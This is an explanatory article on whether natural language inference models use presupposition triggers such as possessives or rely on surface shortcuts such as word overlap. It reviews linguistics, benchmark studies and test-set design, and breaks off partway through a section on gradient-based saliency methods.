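# Using saliency and attention to tell whether language inference models rely on presupposition triggers or surface shortcuts

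## Presupposition triggers, inference labels and surface shortcuts

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how the second relates to the first. Given the premise "Theo brought his wife to the reception", a model should judge that "Theo has a wife" follows. A speaker who says "his wife" takes for granted that Theo has one, so a model that has learned what possessives mean can infer the answer from that phrase. But "Theo" and "wife" also occur in both sentences, so a model that has only learned to answer "follows" when words repeat will give the same answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with saliency, which scores input words by their influence on the output, and attention analysis, which tracks how a model mixes information between words. Using either method requires some knowledge of linguistics and of how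 an NLI model turns text into a label.

### Presupposition, projection and accommodation

A presupposition is something taken for granted in a sentence, and its trigger is the word or construction that introduces it. The triggers listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) include verbs such as "know" and "stop", definite descriptions ("the Prime Minister") and cleft sentences ("It was Jesus who set me free"). Possessives and the adverb "again" are also triggers. Inferring from "Theo brought his wife to the reception" that Theo has a wife takes two steps. The pronoun "his" must first be resolved to Theo rather than another man, and the possessive then implies that he has a wife.

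"Theo brought his wife to the reception" presupposes that Theo is married. It also has ordinary entailments, for instance that he did not come alone. Negation separates the two kinds of inference. "Theo did not bring his wife to the reception" leaves open whether he came alone, but a listener still gathers that he is married. That inference also survives in a question ("Did Theo bring his wife?"), under "perhaps", and in the if-clause of a conditional ("If Theo brought his wife, she met the dean"). Linguists call this projection, and checking for it under negation is the negation test. By one standard definition, which incorporates this test, a sentence S presupposes p if p is true whenever S is true and also whenever the negation of S is true.

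The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several embeddings because negation alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't. Presuppositions can also disappear. Under negation, a speaker can deny the presupposition, as in "Theo didn't bring his wife; he has no wife", whereas "Theo brought his wife, but he has no wife" is incoherent. "If Theo has a wife, he will bring his wife" doesn't commit the speaker to Theo having a wife, because the if-clause already introduces that as a supposition.

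When listeners hear "his wife" without knowing that Theo is married, most quietly add the fact to what they take to be common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. Listeners prefer to accommodate a presupposition in the conversation as a whole rather than inside one clause. For example, they infer from "If Fred is coming to the reception, he may bring his wife" that Fred is married, and hardly anyone treats his marriage as a second condition inside the if-clause. Linguists agree that this preference exists but have not settled on an explanation. Triggers also differ in how easily listeners can accommodate them. A possessive is easy, but "Wilma is pregnant, too", said without context, leaves the listener wondering who else is pregnant.

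Conditionals with the trigger in the second half raise what linguists call the proviso problem, after work by Bart Geurts in 1996. From "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", listeners infer that Theo has a wife. Satisfaction theories, an influential family of accounts, predict something weaker. According to them, a listener evaluates the second clause in a context to which the first has already been added, so the presupposition has to hold only in situations where Theo hates sonnets. These theories therefore predict the presupposition "If Theo hates sonnets, Theo has a wife". Such weaker predictions are sometimes right. "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wet suit" suggests only that he has a wet suit if he dives, while "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he owns one. Some theorists propose that listeners strengthen the conditional when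 it would be an odd thing to assume, but plausibility does not predict all the cases. Theories that do not update local contexts in this way have less trouble with the problem. It remains unresolved, as Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, which turns such conditionals into NLI items.

### The three labels

An NLI item is labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. These labels have an everyday sense that comes from how people wrote the training data. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. They were asked to use the caption and what they knew about the world. Four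 more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and the gold label for each was the one chosen in at least three of the five judgments. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs.

Under instructions like these, entailment means what a reasonable reader would conclude, which is looser than logical consequence, so a presupposition usually counts as entailment. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) explain that, apart from general world knowledge, whatever the premise presupposes is new information, which a reader has to accommodate before recognising that the hypothesis follows. Under the labelling scheme of their test set, IMPPRES, the premise "Theo brought his wife" would give entailment for "Theo has a wife", contradiction for "Theo does not have a wife" and neutral for "Paul has a wife". All three labels stay the same when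 the premise is negated or turned into a question. Ordinary entailments do not survive these changes, so "Did Theo bring his wife?" is neutral towards "Theo brought his wife".

People's judgments mostly support this, though not for every trigger. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected real sentences with ten types of trigger, not including possessives, and wrote a negated version of each. Participants rated how likely the presupposition was. After the ratings were converted to the three labels, the majority label stayed the same under negation for 95.0% of items with numeric determiners such as "both" and 31.3% of items with verbs that take a clause. The researchers deliberately included "say" and "think" in the latter group alongside "realize".

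Because of the proviso problem, conditionals can have two defensible labels. When the sonnets sentence is paired with "Theo has a wife", satisfaction theory predicts neutral, but people usually read the pair as entailment. A single gold label can hide disagreement even when no presupposition is involved. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five new annotators label each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and the majority chose entailment on 31. A model that departs from the gold label on a subtle item has therefore not necessarily missed the trigger.

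### From two sentences to a label

A model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then repeatedly update each token's numbers with information from other positions. The two transformer designs that matter for NLI differ in which positions a token can use information from.

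In an encoder such as BERT, information flows in both directions. An encoder learns by guessing a masked word from the words on both sides, while a left-to-right language model learns by predicting the next word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter an encoder as one sequence. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) gives the order as a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a second separator. The markers are special tokens with their own embeddings. The model can compare "wife" in the premise directly with "wife" in the hypothesis because both are in the same sequence.

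In the usual arrangement the start marker's final representation stands for the whole pair, and a small network on top turns it into three numbers, one per label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses two fully connected layers for this. Other classifiers average the representations of all tokens instead. The three numbers are raw scores (logits), and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

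p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over the three labels

If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3, 1 and −1, their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37. These add up to 23.17, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. The model's label is the one with the highest probability, in this case entailment. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves them unchanged.

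In a decoder, the design of most chatbots, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so premise tokens can't use information from a hypothesis that follows them. Only the last position has access to the entire pair, which is why the classifier in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) puts its special token at the end of the input and computes the label from there.

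Researchers now more often prompt the decoder without modifying it. The prompt contains an instruction, the premise, the hypothesis and a request for a one-letter answer. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Riedler and colleagues map the scores of the three answer letters back to the labels and apply softmax to only those three. They also shuffle which letter stands for which label from item to item, since models can be biased towards a letter or a position in the list regardless of the question.

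Prompt wording matters especially for presuppositions. Azin and colleagues tell the model to output E only "if the hypothesis must always be true". Read strictly, that standard is more demanding than the one SNLI's crowdworkers had. It could push a careful reader towards neutral for "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", so a prompted model's "wrong" answer may reflect the instruction as much as any failure to interpret the possessive.

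### Shortcuts and trigger sensitivity

A surface shortcut is a cue that correlates with a label in the data but is not the reason for it. Word overlap is a familiar example, because in many datasets hypotheses that repeat the premise's words are more often entailed. The position of a phrase or the presence of a particular word can also be a shortcut.

Whether a model relies on the trigger or on a shortcut depends on how its label would change if the sentence were different. A model is trigger-sensitive if its label changes when the trigger's contribution to the meaning changes, and stays the same when only surface features change. A model relies on a shortcut if its label follows a surface cue even when the cue and the meaning support different labels. Most real models will fall somewhere in between, changing their label for some of these edits and not for others.

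Two simple rules can stand in for a model. The possession rule labels the hypothesis based on who has a wife according to the premise. The overlap rule labels it entailment if every content word in the hypothesis (not counting "has" or "is") occurs in the premise, and neutral otherwise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Possession rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theo brought his wife. | Theo has a wife. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
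| Theo did not bring his wife. | Theo has a wife. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Theo brought Paul's wife. | Theo has a wife. | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Theo brought his wife. | Theo is married. | entailment | entailment | neutral |

Both rules score 100% on a test of 100 items like the first two rows. They would also score 100% on 10,000 such items, because every item contains both the trigger and the overlap, so the rules always predict the same label. If we add 100 items like the third row to the original 100, the possession rule stays at 100% while the overlap rule drops to 50%. Accuracy can distinguish two explanations only if the test includes items for which they predict different labels.

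Jeretič and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so discards word order. It got only 49.6% right on MultiNLI, a large NLI corpus drawn from many genres, yet it correctly labelled at least 90% of projected presuppositions as entailments, against at least 80% for BERT. Those figures exclude items where a model had failed a control, for example by treating a question as if it asserted its content. Without that filter, a model that ignored negation could score well by accident. When the researchers changed the hypothesis so that the right answer became neutral, no model was reliably above chance.

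The bag-of-words result is weaker evidence of a surface shortcut than it seems. As the researchers point out, a trigger generally introduces its presupposition wherever it appears in the sentence, so a model without word order could still be relying on the trigger. The failure on neutral hypotheses is stronger evidence, since a tendency to predict entailment would produce it. There is also little reason to think that the models learned about triggers from NLI training. When three experts reviewed 200 MultiNLI pairs, at least two of them agreed on only eight cases of presupposition.

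Parrish and colleagues saw the same risk in their own corpus, where most items were entailments and many hypotheses repeated much of the premise. For 200 items, they wrote a minimally different hypothesis that no longer followed from the premise. For example, "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group" presupposes that the town has two sides. The altered hypothesis changes "two" to "three", which changes the label but leaves the overlap with the premise nearly the same.

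### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution gives each input token a score meant to measure how much the token contributed to the model's output. Saliency methods compute these scores from gradients. Researchers often examine attention weights for the same purpose. These weights are the proportions in which a transformer layer combines information from different positions.

These methods are appealing because they examine how the model handles a particular sentence, even one on which both rules in the table would agree. But an attribution is faithful only if it reflects what the model used, whereas it is plausible if it looks sensible to people. Suppose a model follows the overlap rule, and an attribution for "Theo brought his wife" gives the highest scores to "his" and "wife". A linguist would find this very plausible because those words make up the trigger phrase, but it is unfaithful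 because the rule doesn't use "his". A faithful attribution would favour "Theo" and "wife", and a hurried reader could still mistake the high score on "wife" for sensitivity to the possessive.

A faithful attribution can also look implausible. If a model bases its label partly on a full stop or a separator, a faithful attribution will give that token a high score. Asking people whether the highlighted words make sense therefore measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the attribution with the model's behaviour, for example by changing the highlighted words and checking whether the label changes.

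## Building sentence pairs that separate the trigger from other cues

A study starts with the test sentences because an attribution is easier to interpret when they have already ruled out some explanations of the model's label. The researcher lists the cues that could lead a model to the right label without the trigger, then writes pairs in which each cue supports a different label from the trigger. Six kinds of cue recur in work on presupposition. The examples use the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer".

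| Cue | How it could produce a label | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "Lawyer" occurs in both sentences, which leads to entailment | Use a synonym in the premise |
| Names | "Theo" occurs in both sentences, which leads to entailment | Keep "Theo" but give the lawyer to someone else |
| Negation | "Not" or "no" in the hypothesis leads to contradiction | Pair a negated hypothesis with a premise that leaves the matter open |
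| Particular words | "Exactly" or "no one" goes with one label in the data | Use the word with all three labels |
| Sentence frame | Premises such as "If ..., it's okay" all get the same label | Use each frame with several labels |
| Trigger position | The possessive always comes early in the premise | Move the possessive without changing its meaning |

### Word overlap, from HANS to current models

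*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs whose hypotheses reuse the words of their premises. Half the pairs are entailments, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with "The actor advised the lawyer". The other half are not, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, answered entailment nearly every time, so they got almost all the true entailments right but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where chance is 50%. Their training data did little to discourage this, since entailment was the right answer for 2,158 of MultiNLI's high-overlap pairs and the wrong answer for only 261.

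Later encoders can do much better. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap helps minus accuracy on those where it misleads. After one pass through the training data, the smaller BERT scored 97.3% and 3.6%, a difference of 93.7 points. After six passes it scored 62.0% and 43.5%, a difference of 18.5 points. The smaller difference doesn't show that BERT had learned the inferences, since its average accuracy was still only about 53%. Over the same extra training, its accuracy on an ordinary test, MultiNLI's development set, rose only from 83.8% to 84.5%. The large version of RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type, did learn the inferences, scoring 99.6% and 92.4% on the two sets of HANS pairs.

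Results from 2026 still depend heavily on the model. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning scored between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of HANS pair where overlap misleads, and 52.4% overall. Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, scored 52.3% overall in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Both totals are close to the 50% that a constant answer would score, but Gemma's total alone doesn't show whether it gave a constant answer or guessed. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that HANS could still separate stronger from weaker models in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, which include models with up to 405 billion parameters.

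More recent and larger models also benefit from shortcuts that HANS does not cover. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI items and gave what was left to eight large language models. They calculated how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score before deletion − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 83.3% to 58.3% keeps half of its accuracy above chance (R = 50). The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a corpus whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception. It kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

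To check whether the models had memorized MultiNLI during training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, most of them from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items written to avoid its known cues. Removing function words, which include cues such as "not", reversed that advantage. This is good evidence that the models relied on shortcuts rather than memory. Researchers can't apply this method unchanged to possessives, because "his" is also a function word and deleting function words would remove the trigger along with the cues.

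### Test sets for presupposition

Three test sets from 2020 to 2023 separate the trigger from other cues in different ways. For IMPPRES, Jeretič and colleagues used templates to generate 100 groups of 19 sentence pairs for each type of trigger. Fifteen of the pairs combine each of five forms of the premise (plain, negated, with a modal such as "it's possible that", as a question and as a conditional) with each of three hypotheses: the presupposition, its negation and the same claim about someone else. The other four pairs are controls, such as "Did Jo's cat yawn?" with "Jo's cat yawned".

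On the plain premises, BERT always inferred existence from possessives and cleft sentences, but almost never inferred "There are exactly two flowers that bloomed" from "Both flowers that bloomed died". The researchers suspected that the word "exactly" was part of the cause, because MultiNLI's annotators may have used it disproportionately in neutral hypotheses. If so, the items tested BERT's association of "exactly" with the neutral label as much as its knowledge of "both". Templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta", and regularities that a model could learn if trained on them.

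Parrish and colleagues instead built NOPE from real text. They extracted 2,482 passages from a corpus of American English, kept 1,279 and included the two sentences before each trigger as context. On negated sentences, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another encoder, reached about 89% accuracy where the presupposition survived negation, but only about 32% where people stopped drawing the inference. Accuracy also fell on hypotheses minimally altered to control for overlap, though much less for these two models than for the simpler baselines. Overlap therefore explains only a small part of the two models' success, but they had not learned when context cancels a presupposition.

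Asami and Sugawara (2023), in *PROPRES*, returned to templates to test more combinations. Their 12,000 pairs cross six types of trigger, including "again", "stop" and manner adverbs, with the same five kinds of premise. Each pair that tests a presupposition has a matching control:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor did not shed tears again. | The doctor had shed tears before. | presupposition | entailment |
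| The doctor did not shed tears again. | The doctor shed tears again. | control | contradiction |

The control overlaps almost completely with the premise, so a model that relies on overlap will label it entailment. Verbs such as "shed", "cut" and "hurt" keep the same form after "had", so a model can't infer the label from a change in the verb. Every item also has a version with a negated hypothesis, to detect models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

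The controls revealed failures that the presupposition items alone would not have shown. Given "Did the boy cut the tree again?", DeBERTa correctly labelled the affirmative hypothesis neutral 97.1% of the time. But it also labelled the negated hypothesis a contradiction 97.1% of the time, although a question rules out neither. With "might", it usually labelled affirmative hypotheses as entailment and negated ones as contradiction. The researchers therefore left the models' results on questions and modals out of their main analysis. People also chose the expected neutral label on these controls only about half the time.

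On the remaining items, DeBERTa and people sometimes disagreed sharply. People drew inferences such as "The man hurt others" from "The man did not hurt others seriously" 58.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for DeBERTa. With "again" under negation, DeBERTa drew the inference 95% of the time and people 75.8%. These sentences are ambiguous, since "The man did not shed tears again" can also mean that he once more shed no tears, so people may have drawn the inference less often because of this second reading rather than because the presupposition is weak.

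Prompted chat models have trouble with similar controls. In *There is No Spoon* (2026), Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster studied existential presuppositions, such as the inference from "All unicorns hit the ball" to "There was at least one unicorn". Before the main test, they gave each model 1,600 pairs whose hypothesis repeated or negated the clause in the premise. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got every plain sentence right but only 1.25% of conditionals, 6% of sentences with "might" and 4.5% of questions. Gemma 3 12B got 32.5%, 8.5% and 0% on those three types.

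The researchers attributed these errors to the models treating negation as contradiction, so they gave the prompted models only affirmative hypotheses in the main test. But half the pretest hypotheses were affirmative, so a model that failed only on negated ones would still have scored 50%. The scores were near zero, so the models must also have got most of the affirmative hypotheses wrong, as they would if they relied on word overlap. Word overlap is less of a problem in the main test, because "There was at least one unicorn" shares only one content word with its premise.

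Fine-tuning on NLI data corrected most of the pretest errors. In the main test, the fine-tuned models inferred existence less often under "might" and in questions, and less often from weak determiners such as "some" than from strong ones such as "every", as linguists expect. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how closely the strength of these effects matches people's judgments.

In the paper's second experiment, the researchers left the trigger sentence unchanged and put another sentence before it, such as "There is a world where unicorns were fictional". This lowered the fine-tuned Llama's average probability of entailment to between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on the form of the premise. Neither the trigger nor its overlap with the hypothesis can explain the drop by itself, because both stayed the same. Azin and colleagues have since built a dataset for conditionals.

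### When the trigger is itself a cue

A model can also react to a trigger without using its meaning. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) embedded the premises of simple NLI pairs under triggers such as "She realized that", which leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" is neutral towards "These persons were inhabiting the home", and so is "The owner was aware that these persons were allegedly inhabiting the home". People labelled samples of the various pairs with 97.55% accuracy overall.

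The table shows the percentage of entailment answers before and after embedding. Entailment is the correct answer for the pronoun pairs, such as "A balloon hit a light post" with "Something hit a light post", but not for the "allegedly" pairs, which also include other adverbs of uncertainty.

| Model | Pronoun pairs: alone | Pronoun pairs: under triggers | "Allegedly" pairs: alone | "Allegedly" pairs: under triggers |
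|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 53.0 | 72.3 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31.0 | 32.0 | 89.9 | 58.4 |

The three OpenAI models answered "entailment" at least as often when the premise was embedded under a trigger as when it was in its original form, whatever the correct label was. LLaMA 2 did not follow this pattern, and a later version of ChatGPT mostly answered "entailment" less often for embedded premises. Word overlap is an unlikely cause, because the embedded premises were longer and overlapped less with their hypotheses than the original premises did.

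GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT also answered entailment more often when the premise followed a phrase such as "I suspect", which should have made every label neutral. Those two models may therefore have been responding to any introductory clause rather than to triggers in particular. GPT-4 correctly moved towards neutral, although it still answered entailment on 97% of the pronoun pairs. These models are long out of date, but a test that checks only whether triggers raise entailment would have the same weakness with a new model. The test also needs pairs in which the trigger is present and entailment is wrong.

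### Editing IMPPRES

Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on edited versions of IMPPRES. One edit, made only to the possessive items, removed the possessed noun. "Alice's painting is amazing" became "Alice is amazing", while the hypothesis remained "Alice has a painting". Another replaced names in the premise, so that the two sentences were about different people. Two further edits kept the original labels. One cut each premise to its first half, and the other shuffled the words of both sentences. On the possessive items, the models' accuracy was as follows:

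| Edit | Correct labels | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all three | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Possessed noun removed | all neutral | 62.4% | 35.2% |
| Names replaced | neutral if a name changed | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| First half of premise only | as before | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| Words shuffled | as before | 52.2% | 50.6% |

BERT's individual predictions suggest that it responded to the removal of the possessive, although Kabbara and Cheung concluded that the models missed it. Of the 707 pairs that BERT had originally labelled entailment, only four kept that label after the possessed noun disappeared. Most of its errors came from the 941 pairs that it had labelled contradiction. It kept that label for 529 of them, although nothing in the new premise conflicted with the hypothesis. BERT would make these errors if it were relying on negation in the hypothesis.

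The overall drop from 70.6% to 62.4% is also hard to interpret because the correct labels changed. On the original items, BERT had about 99% accuracy for entailment and contradiction but only 31.5% for neutral. The edited items are all neutral, so its 62.4% accuracy on them is nearly double its original accuracy on neutral items. A model that always answered neutral would have scored 100% on the edited items. The overlap rule would have too, because the edit removes "painting" from the premise and leaves it in the hypothesis. The edit can therefore reveal when a model ignores the change, as RoBERTa apparently often did, but it can't show whether a correct answer comes from knowledge of possessives or from word overlap.

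The name edit is more informative. It changes only the owner, leaving the possessive and the repeated noun in place, and both models did badly on it. The same happened on the cleft sentences, where BERT fell from 63.0% to 15.8%. A model that understood possessives would have detected that the painting now belonged to someone else. BERT may have ignored the possessive, or it may have detected that someone owned a painting without matching the owner. Either way, its original score of 70.6% overstated how well it handled possessives.

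Cutting the premises had little effect on the possessive items because their possessives are always in the first half, so the cut leaves the trigger intact. This fixed position also means that IMPPRES can't separate the effect of the possessive from the effect of its position. Across all trigger types and both models, accuracy rose in 13 of 18 comparisons, even though the cut often removed the information needed for the right label.

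Shuffling the words lowered BERT's accuracy on the possessive items by 18 points, less than one might expect given that the sentences no longer made sense. BERT still scored about 10 points above the 42.1% that always answering neutral would get on the original labels. As with the bag-of-words model, though, success without word order is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

Kabbara and Cheung also looked for cues in 100 random items per trigger type. For "all", as in "All six roses that bloomed died", BERT's accuracy was 48.68% when the hypothesis contained "exactly" and 16.67% when it didn't. Among the items with "exactly", accuracy was 72% when the premise was negated and 44.61% otherwise. The sample is small, and these last two percentages correspond to about 8 of 11 items and 29 of 65.

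In the cleft items, every hypothesis with "no one" was a contradiction. BERT got all of these right, but only 52.78% of the other items. It may have relied on "no one" as a shortcut, but a model that understood clefts would also get these hypotheses right. Distinguishing the two explanations would require hypotheses with "no one" that are neutral or entailed.

Other patterns produced consistent errors, which are stronger evidence. When the same verb appeared in both sentences in nearly the same form, as in "Rene might have hidden" with "Rene hid", BERT wrongly answered entailment in 85% of cases. In the possessive items, it wrongly answered entailment for 85% of premises with the frame "If ..., it's okay". With verbs such as "leave", it wrongly answered neutral in 81.25% of cases with the same frame. The frame's effect therefore varied with the trigger, which a researcher who tested only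 one trigger would have missed.

Some of the lowest scores may be partly due to flaws in the test. BERT got only 30.4% on change-of-state verbs, 11.1% on the inference that exactly one person did what a cleft describes, and 23.3% on the uniqueness of possessions. When Asami and Sugawara collected human labels for part of IMPPRES, those three types were also the hardest for people, who matched the expected label on plain premises 66% to 74% of the time. For example, people weren't certain that "Omar is hiding Ben" means Ben had been out in the open.

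### Four sentences about a lawyer

A better edit removes the possessive without removing the noun, and changes the noun without removing the possessive. Four premises can do this for the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer":

| Premise | Correct label | Possession | Word overlap | Name, frame or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theo will phone his lawyer. | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
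| Theo will phone a lawyer. | neutral | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| Theo will phone his attorney. | entailment | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Theo will phone an attorney. | neutral | neutral | neutral | entailment |

The three right-hand columns give the predictions of rival accounts. "Theo will phone a lawyer" is neutral because he may be calling one for the first time. A model that relies on overlapping content words gets two labels right and two wrong. A model that relies on the name, the frame "Theo will phone ..." or the position of the last noun gets the same score, because those features are the same in all four sentences. The most useful comparison is between "a lawyer" and "his attorney", where the possessive and the repeated noun support opposite labels.

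Counting every word makes that contrast stronger. The premise with "a lawyer" contains three of the four words in "Theo has a lawyer", while the premise with "his lawyer" contains only two. A model that responds to word overlap should therefore favour entailment more for "a lawyer", even though the possessive in "his lawyer" is what supports entailment.

One other shortcut, answering entailment whenever the premise contains "his", fits all four labels. The results of Basmov and colleagues suggest that a model could do something like this. The premise "Theo will phone his dentist" exposes the shortcut because it contains "his" but the correct label is neutral. "Theo will phone Paul's lawyer" tests whether the model identifies the owner, which BERT failed to do when Kabbara and Cheung changed the names.

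"Phoned" is a better verb than "fired" because phoning a lawyer doesn't imply having one, whereas "Theo fired a lawyer" does suggest it and would make the second premise ambiguous. "Lawyer" is a better noun than "mother" because nearly everyone would accept "Theo has a mother" without reading the premise. "Attorney" and "lawyer" are close synonyms in American English, but a model might not treat them that way. The pair "Theo has an attorney" and "Theo has a lawyer" tests this. If the model doesn't label that pair entailment, a mistake on "his attorney" is weak evidence about how it handles possessives.

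A full set would repeat the pattern with other names, verbs and nouns, such as "doctor" and "physician". Negating the premises tests projection without changing any of the four labels. Changing the word order, as in "It is his lawyer that Theo will phone", tests whether the model depends on the trigger's position. A small shift towards entailment may not change the label, so researchers can also compare the entailment margins of the four sentences.

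### Checking the set before using it

The simplest check is to count the labels and calculate what always giving the same answer would score. Each group of 19 pairs in IMPPRES has five entailments, six contradictions and eight neutral pairs, so always answering neutral scores 8/19, or 42.1%. BERT's 30.4% on change-of-state verbs is below that. The four lawyer pairs have two entailments and two neutral labels, so always answering entailment or always answering neutral scores 50%.

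A second hypothesis, "Theo has no lawyer", contradicts the two premises with "his" and is neutral towards the two with "a" or "an". Of the eight pairs, two are now entailments, two are contradictions and four are neutral. Always answering neutral still scores 50%, and a model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction gets only half of the new pairs right.

A stricter score gives credit only when a model labels all four premises correctly for "Theo has a lawyer". A constant answer and the overlap rule then both score zero, and random guessing among three labels has a 1 in 81 chance of success. The rule based on "his" still scores 100%, so the set still needs the dentist sentence.

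Counting how often the model gives each label also helps, since unusual input can push it towards one of them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed nouns from MultiNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label on 87% of items, up from 52% on the originals. Judged by raw accuracy, it seemed to keep only 22% of its above-chance performance. The researchers then corrected for any constant preference for one label by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest. With this correction, the model kept 49%.

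A hypothesis-only model tests for cues that don't involve the premise. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small encoder trained on SNLI reached 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where chance was 33.3%. The paper argues that 61.6% should be the baseline for SNLI, and that a score below it probably reflects shortcuts. This warning is reasonable, but a model could score 60% by getting different items right from the hypothesis-only model. Comparing the two models item by item would reveal this.

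In the lawyer set, each hypothesis appears equally often with two different labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't score above 50%. This protects against cues such as "no" and "exactly" when they occur in the hypothesis, but not against overlap, which depends on both sentences.

Finally, several people should label the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Some may assume that anyone who phones a lawyer has one, and so label "Theo will phone a lawyer" as entailment. In NOPE, five people rated each item, and all five agreed on only 38.7% of items, well below the rate for SNLI. Asami and Sugawara collected an average of 56.7 labels per pair for their sample of PROPRES, enough to estimate how divided people are. ChaosNLI, a collection of relabelled NLI items used in *Lost in Inference*, has 100 labels for each of more than 4,500 items.

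Researchers then have to decide how to handle disagreement over labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept a new item only if all its labels matched the intended one. This makes a wrong answer easier to interpret but removes the cases where context and wording make presuppositions uncertain. It can also discard a lot of material when sentences come in groups. If each sentence has a 90% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, all four sentences in a group pass only about 66% of the time. To get 100 complete groups, a researcher would need to write about 152.

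## Computing saliency for an entailment or neutral label

Once the test pairs are ready, a researcher can compute how much each token contributed to the model's answer. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that the standard gradient methods all explain a single number, such as the score of one class. We call this number F and use the entailment score for now. Token i enters the model as an embedding xᵢ, a list of d numbers, and xᵢₖ is the k-th of them. The symbol x stands for all the embeddings, including those of the special tokens.

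### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient of F with respect to xᵢ is a list of d rates of change, ∂F/∂xᵢₖ, one for each number xᵢₖ in the embedding. If ∂F/∂xᵢₖ equals 2, raising xᵢₖ by 0.01 while holding everything else fixed raises F by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives these rates for every token in one backward pass through the model.

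The plain gradient method usually scores a token by the L2 norm of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. The norm measures how fast F changes as the embedding moves in the direction that changes F fastest. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that favours entailment from one that counts against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the results:

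score of token i = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

If the embedding of "his" shrank to zero, each xᵢₖ would change by −xᵢₖ. If the partial derivatives also stayed constant, F would fall by exactly the score, which is the sum of each xᵢₖ times its partial derivative. The method therefore compares the input with a vector of zeros, even though the researcher never chose that comparison, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. For an embedding of (0.5, −1) and a gradient of (2, 0.4), the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while the L2 norm of the gradient is 2.04.

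The rates do not stay constant in a real model, and the estimate can fail completely. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that is equivalent to the following rule:

F = min(1, t + o)

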